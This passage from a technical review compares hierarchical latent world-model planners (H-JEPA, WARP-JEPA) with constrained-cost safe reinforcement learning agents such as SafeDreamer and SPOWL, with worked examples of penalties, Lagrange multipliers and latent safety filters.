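To measure what the separate latent spaces add, Zhang and colleagues built a version of HWM that used the same code, data and settings as H-JEPA, but in which all levels shared the level-1 space. This version had a higher mean success rate than LeWorldModel in all four environments, so planning over several time scales helped even without separate latent spaces. On AntMaze, three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as the HWM version. H-JEPA's advantage was smaller on Cube, and the two performed similarly on FourRoom and Push-T.

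AntMaze suits H-JEPA particularly well because a run succeeds if the ant comes close enough to the goal position, whatever its pose. A level that discards information about the legs therefore still keeps what is needed to judge success.

Training data also mattered. In a separate experiment with two levels, Zhang and colleagues trained each level separately and varied the recordings it learned from. Success on AntMaze was 67 per cent when level 1 learned from random exploration and level 2 from purposeful walks towards goals. When they swapped the two datasets, it was 2 per cent. The lower level seems to need data with a wide variety of movements, and the upper level data with movements towards goals.

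### Better scores or easier searches

H-JEPA changes how the planner measures distance to the goal and splits the search into shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by planning with only the level-1 world model while measuring the goal distance in different latent spaces. For example, they passed the last predicted state and the goal through the encoders up to level 3 and measured the distance there. The predictions and the planner's settings stayed the same.

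On FourRoom, this change alone raised the three-level model's success rate from 43 to 71 per cent, about half of the full hierarchy's improvement to 96. On AntMaze, the best upper-level distance gave 31 per cent with the two-level model, compared with 39 for its full hierarchy, but only 22 per cent with the three-level model, compared with 73. The large gain from the third level therefore came mostly from planning with it, rather than from a better score for a single long search. On Cube and Push-T, where the upper levels had discarded little, using their distances brought no clear benefit and sometimes made planning worse.

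Maps of the distances in one AntMaze model suggest why the higher-level spaces can help. At level 1, the distance to a chosen point was nearly the same everywhere except close to that point, so a gradient search far from the goal had almost no slope to follow. At the higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that a shorter straight-line distance between latent states means real progress. In a maze, two points on either side of a wall may look similar but be far apart on foot. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) adds that the distance may work well for states close to the goal but barely differ between states that are, say, 50 and 51 steps away.

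Shorter searches avoid much of this problem. Zhang and colleagues measured how steadily the distance fell along expert recordings, on a scale where 1 means it never rose. The level-1 distance to the final goal scored between 0.48 and 0.75, depending on the environment, and the distance to the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1.00. Shorter rollouts also accumulate less error. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much worse a plan can be than the best one, and this limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. To look about 100 simulator steps ahead on AntMaze, the one-level planner makes 23 successive predictions, while the top level of the three-level planner makes 5.

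### Distances that behave like a critic

Another way to improve the score is to train the distance itself to estimate the remaining cost, so that it does the work of a critic. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, charge a cost of 1 for every step on which the agent has not reached the goal. They then train the encoder so that the distance $d$ from a state $s_t$ to a goal $g$ satisfies, as nearly as possible,

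$$d(s_t, g) = 1 + \gamma \, d(s_{t+1}, g)$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the next state in the recording. If the next state is 9 from the goal and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the current state should be about 9.9 from it. This is the same bootstrapping that TD-MPC2 uses for its critics, but it needs no task rewards. The recordings contain random movements, many of which lead away from the goal, so the training gives more weight to steps that imply a shorter route than the current estimate.

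Destrade and colleagues compared this with an ordinary JEPA whose latent states had a similar safeguard against collapse. They ran the tests in a room divided by a wall with a door, with small or large movements, and in a set of unfamiliar mazes. They also tried a quasi-distance, which can be different from A to B than from B to A.

| Training method | Wall, small movements | Wall, large movements | Maze |
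|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary JEPA | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Distance trained as a value | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Quasi-distance trained as a value | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The quasi-distance was best throughout, but the ordinary distance did worse than the baseline in the mazes. Training the encoder on both prediction and the value reduced success in most cases, compared with training it on the value alone.

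The method is least reliable far from the goal, partly because of the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, states 10 and 20 steps away should have distances of about 9.6 and 18.2, which are easy to tell apart. States 300 and 310 steps away should have distances of 95.1 and 95.6, and a small error in either could reverse their order. Destrade and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of latent spaces as a remedy, which is close to what H-JEPA does.

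Other systems leave the world model unchanged and learn a new score to use with it. *Time-to-Goal* trains a separate network to measure progress in time. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns its score from the number of steps between pairs of states in demonstrations and uses it to rank LeWorldModel's rollouts. All these scores measure only time, so a quick route past a hazard would get a better score than a slower, safer one.

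### A test on robot recordings

Zhang and colleagues also trained H-JEPA on Droid, the dataset of real robot arm recordings that V-JEPA 2-AC and HWM used. Training failed at first because the scene, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next but stay the same within each, so the encoder could make near-perfect predictions by representing the room and leaving out the arm. SIGReg didn't prevent this, because the latent states still varied between recordings.

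Adding a third term to the loss fixed this. The term requires a small network to infer the action taken between two successive latent states, which it can't do unless the states contain information about the arm. The planner worked with this term, but performance was zero without it.

The researchers had no simulator they could run for Droid, so they compared planned hand movements with a human operator's in 16 held-out pick-and-place clips, without moving a robot arm. A score of 100 per cent means the plan followed the operator's path exactly, and 0 means it was no closer than staying still. Two-level H-JEPA scored higher than both the one-level model and the HWM version, and it needed less computation than the one-level model.

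It is unclear how far this would carry over to a real arm. When Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on simulated Cube tasks, no run below a certain score succeeded, but most runs above it also failed. A plan can follow almost the whole path and still miss the grasp. They therefore treat a higher score as evidence that one planner is better, but not of how much better it is. HWM's real trials are still the stronger evidence that planning at two levels helps a physical arm.

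### Learned proposals in place of gradient search

H-JEPA's planner is slow. On the longer tasks, Li and colleagues found that gradient search took about 97 per cent of the running time, and an average AntMaze episode with four levels took 92 seconds on a powerful processor. Their system, WARP-JEPA, keeps H-JEPA's world models frozen and replaces most of the search with networks called proposers. The top-level proposer generates 32 plans, and each lower-level proposer generates 16. The world model predicts the outcome of each plan, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest cost.

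The proposers learn from two signals. The first is the predicted cost of their plans, with nearly all the weight on the best plan in each set. This lets the others specialise, so one can go left around an obstacle and another right. The second rewards a set for having at least one plan close to the recorded actions, which discourages plans that score well only in the world model.

In the default version, the top-level proposer builds plans one macro-action at a time and queries the world model after each one. The table compares this version with gradient search on the same models.

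| Task and number of levels | Success, gradient search | Success, WARP-JEPA | Seconds per episode, gradient search | Seconds per episode, WARP-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, 2 | 45.3% | 78.7% | 78.9 | 5.7 |
| AntMaze, 3 | 58.7% | 80.7% | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| AntMaze, 4 | 62.0% | 84.0% | 92.5 | 7.2 |
| FourRoom, 2 | 83.3% | 100.0% | 45.1 | 2.9 |
| Push-T, 2 | 40.8% | 64.7% | 25.3 | 1.3 |
| Cube, 2 | 48.0% | 74.0% | 3.4 | 1.2 |

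Across all versions and settings, WARP-JEPA was 10 to 19 times as fast on the longer tasks and about 3 times as fast on Cube. These times include the short gradient search it still uses near the end of an episode, when the upper levels are no longer in use.

A closer study of two-level Push-T helps explain why less searching gave better results. Gradient search found plans with a typical predicted cost of 17, while a human expert's actions had a predicted cost of 215. The search had evidently found errors in the world model, as it did in Liu and colleagues' maze. WARP-JEPA's plans had a predicted cost of 74 and stayed much closer to the expert's actions. These plans succeeded in 48 per cent of 150 trials, compared with 42 per cent for gradient search, but the difference is too small to be sure of in that test. Adding five gradient steps to WARP-JEPA's best plan cut its predicted cost to 23,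 but over 350 trials the success rate stayed at about 51 per cent.

In the same study, the robot needed both good proposals and a way to compare them, but not long optimisation. It succeeded in 19 per cent of trials when the top-level proposer generated one plan, 42 per cent with 8 plans to choose from, and 48 per cent with all 32. Averaging the 32 plans instead of using the world model to choose one gave 28 per cent, and choosing among 32 random plans gave 0.

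This makes the difference between reactive and deliberative control a matter of degree. A proposer that offers one plan is close to a reactive policy. With more proposals, the agent compares more predicted futures before it acts. The results probably exaggerate the value of comparing, because a proposer trained to offer 32 different plans is at a disadvantage when it can offer only one. Even so, a brief comparison worked better than either extreme on these tasks.

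If a designer added a safety rule to WARP-JEPA's score, the planner could apply it only to the 32 proposed plans. If all of them went through a doorway where a person was standing, a penalty would raise all their costs and the robot would have no other route to choose. The proposers would need to be retrained with the new cost, or the planner would need to go back to searching.

### A safety rule that depends on discarded detail

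Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a safety rule, so any claim about how H-JEPA's levels would affect one is inferred from the design and the probes.

Suppose a delivery robot uses H-JEPA and must not hit people. A person in a corridor is like the distractor in FourRoom in that the robot doesn't control where they go and can't easily predict where they will be in 40 steps. If the upper levels learned to drop people as they dropped the distractor, a corridor would have nearly the same latent state with or without a person in it. Any penalty computed from that state would also be nearly the same. Neither raising the penalty's weight nor using a hard constraint would help, because both depend on information that the state no longer contains.

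Other rules would still work at the upper levels. The probes recovered the ant's position at every level, so a rule against entering a certain area could work there and would benefit from planning further ahead. Detail is lost gradually, with the probes' errors growing from level to level, so a rule might become less reliable before it stopped working.

Level 1 would still represent the person, but H-JEPA's score would ignore them there as well. Lifting passes level 1's predictions through the level-2 encoder, so two plans that differ only in what this encoder discards get the same score. The designer would have to add a term that reads the level-1 states directly:

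$$J = \lVert E^{(2)}(\hat z_2^{(1)}) - \hat z_1^{(2)} \rVert^2 + w \, c_{\text{safe}}(\hat z_1^{(1)}, \hat z_2^{(1)})$$

Here $c_{\text{safe}}$ is the predicted danger and $w$ its weight. This could stop the robot from walking into someone, but level 1 looks only 10 simulator steps ahead and doesn't choose the route. If the subgoal lay behind the person, level 1 would have to accept the danger or stop short. The upper level would then plan again from almost the same latent state and probably choose the same subgoal, even if another corridor was free.

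The Droid experiment suggests a partial remedy. The encoder dropped information about the arm when trained on prediction alone, and an extra training term made it keep that information. A similar term could require the upper levels to keep information about people. People would still be hard to predict, so over 40 steps an upper level could learn at most how likely a route is to bring the robot close to someone. A rule at that level would have to limit this risk.

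## SafeDreamer and SPOWL: safety as a second cost with a limit

H-JEPA, HWM and TD-MPC2 each plan with a single score that contains no safety rule. Two agents for simulated robots, SafeDreamer and SPOWL, compute a second score for safety and try to keep it below a limit. SafeDreamer, from the 2023 paper *SafeDreamer* by Huang, Ji and colleagues, works mainly from camera images. SPOWL, which Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) introduced in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, builds on TD-MPC2. Researchers in this area usually measure the task by reward and use "cost" only for safety violations. Both agents have a cost critic, trained only on those violations, so a plan can count as dangerous because of what is likely to happen after its rollout ends.

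### Constrained decision processes

Both agents start from a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that takes actions and receives rewards, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a safety cost $c$ for each step and a budget $d$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

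$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t \, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ are the discount factors for reward and cost, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over starting states, chance events and the policy's random choices. If $c$ is 1 whenever the robot touches something it should avoid and 0 otherwise, and costs are not discounted, then $d$ is the maximum average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode.

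A hard constraint on plans is stricter than an average budget because each plan has to meet it. An agent with an average budget can exceed it in some episodes if it stays far enough below it in others.

### Fixed penalties

The simplest method gives the safety cost a fixed weight $w$ and maximises $r - wc$, which *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) calls a penalised reward. Any ordinary planner can do this, but the designer has to find the right weight. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020), a policy becomes overcautious if the weight is too large and tends to ignore the constraint if it is too small.

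The right penalty weight $w$ depends on the world model's predictions. Suppose a shortcut saves 4 units, and the model correctly predicts a 2 per cent chance of a collision. The penalty for the shortcut is $0.02w$, so the planner takes the longer route only if $w$ is above 200. If the model wrongly predicts 0.5 per cent, $w$ must be above 800. A weight of 300 would keep the robot off the shortcut with the correct prediction, but not with the wrong one. A hard limit on the probability of a collision has the same weakness. With a limit of 1 per cent, the planner would reject the shortcut at a predicted 2 per cent and accept it at 0.5 per cent.

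There are also plans that no fixed weight can select. Take three plans and a safety budget of 1:

| Plan | Reward | Safety cost | Score with $w=1$ | Score with $w=3$ | Score with $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

With a hard constraint, the planner rules out A and picks C, which has a higher reward than B. With a fixed weight $w$, C beats A only if $w$ is above 4 and beats B only if $w$ is below 2, so no fixed weight selects C. The planner picks A when $w$ is below 3 and B when it is above 3. On a graph of reward against cost, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a fixed weight never selects a plan below such a line. If C had a reward of 8, any $w$ between 2 and 4 would select it.

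An agent that chose A and B equally often would get an average reward of 7 at an average cost of 1, which meets the budget and gives a higher average reward than C. But A always has a cost of 2, so half of the runs would exceed the budget, even if the designer wanted every run to stay within it.

### Weights that adjust themselves

Instead of fixing the weight, an agent can adjust it according to the violations it observes. The adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. After a batch of episodes with average cost $C_k$, the agent updates it:

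$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0, \; \lambda_k + \eta \, (C_k - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and falls when the cost is under it. If the update uses real costs, it can compensate for a poor prediction. In the shortcut example, suppose the budget allows almost no collisions. The real collisions would then keep pushing the multiplier up until it passed 800, although the robot would have to collide many times first.

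With the three plans, a multiplier that starts at 0 makes the agent choose A, which is over budget, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 3, the agent switches to B, which is under budget, and the multiplier falls. The agent keeps switching between A and B and gets close to the average reward of 7 at a cost of 1. But if training stopped when the multiplier was just below 3, the finished agent would always choose A.

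Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a small monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much time as it can in a place between them. It can solve the task by choosing randomly among the available moves, but no fixed weights guarantee a solution. If time in either region is worth less than time in between, the agent spends half its time in between, which is too much. If time in either region is worth more, the agent can stay in one region forever. If all three are worth the same, every policy gets the same score, including those that never visit one of the regions.

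To fix this, they give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input and keep updating them while the trained agent acts. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run, with a reward close to the best possible. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the agent can measure its averages without bias, and that some policy meets every requirement with some margin. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the agent can still fall short for a time.

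#### The augmented version

An ordinary multiplier changes only after violations have happened, so the cost can swing above and below the limit. The PID Lagrangian, a variant named after a common type of industrial controller, dampens these swings by also responding directly to the size of the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising.

The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term. Let $\Delta$ be the cost minus the budget. The agent subtracts a penalty $\Psi$ from the reward and then updates the multiplier:

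$$\Psi = \lambda \Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu \Delta$$

The number $\mu$ sets the strength of the squared term. If the update would make the multiplier negative, the agent sets it to 0 and uses $\Psi = -\lambda^2/2\mu$, which doesn't depend on $\Delta$, so the agent gains nothing by being even safer.

This version can select plan C. With $\mu = 3$ and a multiplier of 0, the scores are 8.5 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. The agent chooses A, goes over budget by 1 and raises the multiplier to 3. A and B now both score 5.5, while C still scores 6. The agent chooses C, whose cost equals the budget, so the multiplier stays at 3. SafeDreamer and SPOWL use the augmented Lagrangian to train policy networks from estimated costs, which is much messier than choosing among three known plans.

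### When a penalty matches a limit

A simpler penalty also selects C if it applies only to the excess over the budget:

$$R - \kappa \max(0, \; C - d)$$

Plan A then scores $10 - \kappa$, while B and C keep their full rewards of 4 and 6, so any weight $\kappa$ above 4 makes C the best plan. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty, because a finite weight gives the same answer as the constraint. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a general version for problems where the reward is a concave function of the agent's choice, the cost is convex, and at least one choice has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The weight must then exceed the multiplier at the constrained optimum. This multiplier measures how much extra reward a slightly higher limit would bring, which designers rarely know in advance. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement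 Learning* (2022) gives a similar rule for several constraints, where the weight must be at least the largest multiplier.

The shape of the penalty also affects whether a policy stays within its budget. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constraint only as their weight goes to infinity. For example, if each unit of excess $e$ adds 4 units of reward, a squared penalty with weight $\rho$ changes the score by $4e - \rho e^2$. This is highest at $e = 2/\rho$, so even with a weight of 100, the best policy exceeds the budget by 0.02. With a linear penalty of $5e$, any excess lowers the score. Very large weights on a squared penalty shrink the excess, but they can make training noisy and the policy overcautious.

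The concavity condition rarely holds for neural networks, but constrained decision processes have a property that partly makes up for this. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a general enough class of policies, the problem with the best multiplier has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. In the three-plan example, the best multiplier is 3. If the agent's score falls by 3 for each unit over budget and rises by 3 for each unit under it, A and B both score 7, which is also the average reward from choosing them equally often. But the multiplier doesn't make the agent choose them equally often. Always choosing A would also score 7, so a zero duality gap can give the right value without giving a safe policy.

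The result holds only approximately for policies represented by networks, and it can fail when a rule has to hold for a range of possible world models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is above zero when a transition probability is uncertain and disappears when the probability is known exactly. The uncertain case applies to a planner with a learned world model if its designers want the rule to hold despite prediction errors.

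### SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, an agent that trains a reactive policy on rollouts from its world model. Unlike TD-MPC2's world model, this one learns partly by reconstructing camera images. Huang and colleagues added a network that predicts the safety cost of each step and a cost critic that learns by bootstrapping.

One version of SafeDreamer searches when it acts, using a constrained form of the cross-entropy method. In each of six rounds, the planner rolls out 500 sequences of 15 actions and chooses which to keep as follows:

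1. It adds up the predicted costs of each rollout and scales the total to the length of a whole episode.
2. It counts a sequence as safe if the scaled cost is below the limit.
3. If too few sequences are safe, it keeps those with the lowest cost. Otherwise it discards the unsafe ones and keeps those with the highest reward.

The search therefore looks for safe plans first and then for good ones among them. The limit works as a hard constraint only once there are enough safe candidates. Until then, the planner selects the least dangerous plans it has found, even if all of them exceed the limit.

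The safety check in step 2 leaves out the cost critic to avoid its errors, so the check can miss a hazard more than 15 steps away. A second version also uses the critic. It ranks the safe sequences by reward minus a multiplier times the long-term cost, and adjusts the multiplier with the PID method after each real episode. Huang and colleagues cap the multiplier at 0.1, so it can't rise indefinitely if the robot stays over budget.

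The limit for camera tasks is 2 because the cost predictions are slightly above zero even in safe states. With a limit of 0, every plan might fail the check. A limit of 2 is still strict. If an episode had 1,000 planning steps, a 15-step rollout would need a predicted cost below 0.03 to count as safe.

#### Results and ablations

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, push a box or press buttons without entering hazard zones or hitting objects. Researchers often allow an average cost of 25 per episode on this benchmark. *SGPC* (2026), for instance, uses 25 as its default limit and also tests stricter limits of 15 and 5.

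On five tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, with 94.3 per cent less cost. On two of the tasks it also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which is trained without a safety cost. These results come from a third version of SafeDreamer, which trains its policy with the augmented Lagrangian and acts without searching. They show that a world model is useful for training a safe policy, but give little evidence about planning at the time of acting.

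The basic planner earned more reward than the trained policy on a task with moving obstacles, possibly because it could predict their movements as it acted. The policy did better at pushing a box, where the best technique was for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box. The planners had difficulty finding this technique in a short search.

The amount of reward lost to safety depended on the task. On a simulated Formula One track, SafeDreamer's policy earned a reward of 25.3 with a cost of 0.43, while DreamerV3 earned 32.2 with a cost of 56.4. In a racing game with a cost for skidding, SafeDreamer lost less than 2 per cent of the reward and cut the cost from 580 to 0.04.

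Lowering the cost limit reduced the cost and usually the reward. When Huang and colleagues removed image reconstruction from training, the cost no longer fell. A larger latent state lowered the cost. These results fit the concern about H-JEPA's upper levels, that a safety rule can't work if the latent state has lost the information the rule needs. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost model also helped, probably because they are rare in the data.

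### SPOWL

SPOWL adds five cost critics and several networks that predict the immediate cost to TD-MPC2, and uses the augmented Lagrangian to train a safe policy. Its planner, like TD-MPC2's, plans only three steps ahead, so it relies heavily on the critics to detect danger.

Latyshev and colleagues first tried the constrained cross-entropy method with fixed limits. When they included the cost critics, the estimated costs were high early in training because the policy was still unsafe. Few plans met the limit, so the agent explored little and hardly learned. Higher limits let it learn but sharply increased violations.

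Without the critics, the agent learned faster but could notice hazards too late. The limit also resets each time the agent replans. With a limit of 1 per three-step rollout, a robot could commit about 70 violations in 200 steps while each plan stayed within the limit. Much smaller limits kept it safe but greatly reduced its reward.

#### An adaptive limit and a fallback policy

SPOWL takes its cost limit from the safe policy. In each round of planning, it rolls out action sequences proposed by the policy and calculates their average predicted reward and cost. A candidate sequence qualifies only if its reward is at least as high as the policy's average and its cost is no higher than the policy's average. If the averages were 20 for reward and 0.5 for cost, a sequence with 25 and 0.4 would qualify, but one with 30 and 0.6 would not. The planner keeps the qualifying sequences with the highest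 rewards, or the policy's own sequences if none qualifies.

When the search ends, the critics estimate the reward and cost of the plan's first action and of the action the policy would take. The robot follows the plan only if its action has an estimated reward at least as high as the policy's and an estimated cost no higher. Otherwise it follows the policy. This comparison resembles a safety filter, but it uses the same critics as the planner, so an error in the critics can affect both the plan and the check.

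The adaptive limit is also relative to the policy's predicted cost. If that cost were 5, a plan with a cost of 4.9 could qualify. The limit tightens as the policy becomes safer. The looser limit early on lets the agent explore but does little to prevent harm while the policy is poor.

#### Results against other agents

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with six other agents or settings after five million training steps. In the table, PPO-Lagrangian and CVPO are reactive policies that learn without a world model, and both have a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode. The level 2 goal task has more obstacles than the level 1 task.

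| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals, level 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 15.3 / 22.9 |
| Point robot, goals, level 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 2.0 / 22.6 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 10.1 / 53.6 |
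| Car, goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 20.2 / 34.8 |
| Doggo (four legs), goals | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Ant (four legs), goals | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

SPOWL had a far lower cost than TD-MPC2 on every task. It kept 98 per cent of TD-MPC2's reward on the easier goal task with the point robot, half on the harder one, and 30 per cent on the button task, which has moving obstacles. Avoiding harm evidently reduces reward more in crowded scenes, where more of the fast routes are dangerous.

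Not all of SafeDreamer's zeros show good planning, because it earned almost no reward with Doggo or Ant, and a robot that makes no progress can easily avoid obstacles. On the Ant task it couldn't start collecting data, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and some ended sooner. Latyshev and colleagues also gave every agent position and distance readings, whereas SafeDreamer's main results used camera images.

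Setting a stricter limit did not ensure that an agent met it. When Latyshev and colleagues lowered PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 2, its cost on the easier goal task fell only from 19.7 to 13.5, and its reward fell from 14.5 to 8.5. On the box task its cost rose from 24.2 to 33.5.

#### What the parts of SPOWL contribute

SPOWL used its planner for more than 60 per cent of its actions. Latyshev and colleagues also tested the planner and the policy each on its own. The planner earned more reward than the policy on the easier goal task and caused fewer violations in training on the box task. The policy learned faster with Doggo, a robot that is harder to control, and the planner caught up only near the end of training. Switching between them earned the highest reward on most tasks and helped most clearly on the box task.

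TD-MPC2 takes the lower of two estimates, which is cautious for rewards but not for costs, so Latyshev and colleagues compared other ways of combining the cost critics. In the critics' training targets, using the minimum led to dangerous violations, using the maximum made the agent perform worse, and using the average worked best. In the policy's training, the maximum was generally safer than the average, but on two tasks it reduced the reward without making the robot safer.

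Adding image-style reconstruction to SPOWL's world model reduced its reward without improving safety, the opposite of SafeDreamer's result. The results may differ because SPOWL receives distance readings that already describe nearby obstacles, while SafeDreamer has to extract that information from pixels.

### Violations during training

An agent with low costs at the end of training may have committed many violations earlier. SPOWL's final cost on the easier goal task was 1.5 per episode, but its average during training was 13.3 per 1,000 steps, the usual length of an episode. With Doggo, the final cost was 0.3 and the training average was 28.6. Over five million steps, these averages give total costs of about 66,500 and 143,000. TD-MPC2's total on the easier goal task was about 257,500, so SPOWL's was roughly three-quarters lower, but SPOWL was still far from safe. Latyshev and colleagues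 list early violations as a limitation.

More recent methods do better by starting from existing data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) introduced SOOPER, which begins with a policy trained on recorded data. SOOPER treats uncertain predictions pessimistically by penalising both the reward and the cost estimates. On a real race car, it improved on the initial policy and met its constraint throughout learning.

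*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that stayed safe in every training episode in its experiments and earned more reward than other safe methods, including SOOPER. In one experiment, a set of five models was enough to stay safe. More models gave a wider safety margin but slightly lower performance. Both methods are strong evidence that a robot can learn without thousands of collisions if it has suitable data before it starts.

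A policy can also make its mistakes in the world model instead of the real world. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action policy inside a video-generating world model, using predicted collision costs and a constrained decision process. This avoids real accidents only during that part of training, and the policy can still learn the wrong behavior from errors in the model.

### What a budget on average cost permits

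A budget on average cost allows rare disasters, as does LeCun's idea of choosing the plan with the lowest average cost. For example, a budget of 1 allows an accident with a cost of 100 in one episode in 100. Huang and colleagues average over 10 episodes in their evaluation, which would miss an accident this rare about 90 per cent of the time.

The harm can also fall on the same people every time. Suppose a delivery robot starts equally often from each of 20 buildings. It causes no harm in 19 of them, but in the last it always has a cost of 20. The average cost is 1, which meets the budget, but the people in that building don't benefit from the robot being safe elsewhere. Planning can reduce this problem because a planner checks its plans from the current state, without averaging over buildings. SafeDreamer's planner checks plans this way, but it still accepts a dangerous plan when it has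 found nothing safer.

Discounting is another weakness, because with $\gamma_c = 0.99$ a collision 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent as much as an immediate one. The budget applies to expected cost, so errors in the estimates can lead an agent to exceed it undetected. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that neither Lagrangian methods nor constrained policy optimisation (CPO), another standard technique, guarantees the safety of each individual trajectory.

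### Stricter limits and their price

A designer can limit the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example of one accident in 100 episodes, the worst 5 per cent of episodes have an average cost of 20, so a CVaR limit of 1 would rule the policy out. If the accident happened once in 10,000 episodes, CVaR would be 0.2, and the policy would meet the limit. *SafeMIL* (2025) reports CVaR alongside the average cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Estimating CVaR takes many more episodes than estimating the average, because only the worst ones count, and an agent that has to satisfy a CVaR limit may give up otherwise good routes that carry a small chance of a serious accident.

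Another approach aims to prevent every violation. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero for the standard methods it tests and reports the probability that they stay safe. This counts a single violation as a failure, no matter how many other episodes have none.

A planner can also apply a limit at every predicted state. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trained a network to estimate the distance to the nearest hazard. If $h$ is that distance minus a safety buffer, each step of a plan has to satisfy

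$$h(z_{k+1}) \ge 0.95 \, h(z_k)$$

A robot 1 metre outside the buffer may therefore come no closer than 0.95 metres to it on the next step, and must slow its approach as it gets nearer. The planner starts from a sampled plan and improves it by solving a series of simplified optimisation problems that include this condition. It also reports when it finds no nearby plan that meets the condition.

On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which any violation ended the episode, Younger's planner had fewer violations than MPPI and CEM, but the difference was not statistically significant. MPPI and CEM drew 128 times as many samples in the same time. Younger's planner earned significantly more reward when planning 20 or 30 steps ahead. It was much less safe without a sampled plan to start from. The condition holds only in the world model, and the training data must include measured distances to hazards.

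Strict safety sometimes lowers reward only a little, if at all. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes an agent with a safety filter that checked each action by simulating what would follow. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this agent had no violations and earned at least as much reward as agents with an average budget or no safety rule. With a less reliable filter that used a learned estimate, violations fell sharply but did not disappear. A strict limit lowers reward mainly when the task can't be done well without risk, or when poor estimates make the agent reject safe actions along with dangerous ones.

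## Latent safety filters: a second critic that can overrule the planner

SafeDreamer and SPOWL build safety into the search for a plan. A latent safety filter leaves the search unchanged and checks each action just before the robot executes it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, developed the method for failures that people can easily recognise in a picture but struggle to write as an equation, such as spilling a bag of sweets. Their filter consists of a safety critic, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure, and a safety policy, which takes over when the critic predicts that the robot will come too close.

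### The safety critic

The method adapts Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control theory technique for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. The technique normally requires equations of motion, but Nakamura and colleagues instead use the latent states and predictions of a learned world model.

They label recorded images as safe or failed and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on the corresponding latent states. Its output, the margin, is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The classifier only recognises a failure that has already happened. If a robot yanks an open bag up by its closed end, there is a moment when the sweets are still inside but nothing the robot does can keep them there. The safety critic $V$ has to recognise such states as well. It satisfies

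$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z), \; \max_a V\big(F(z, a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $F$ is the world model. The value of a state is its own margin or the value of the best state the robot can reach next, whichever is lower. Applied step after step, this gives the worst margin still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that, according to the world model, the robot can no longer avoid failure.

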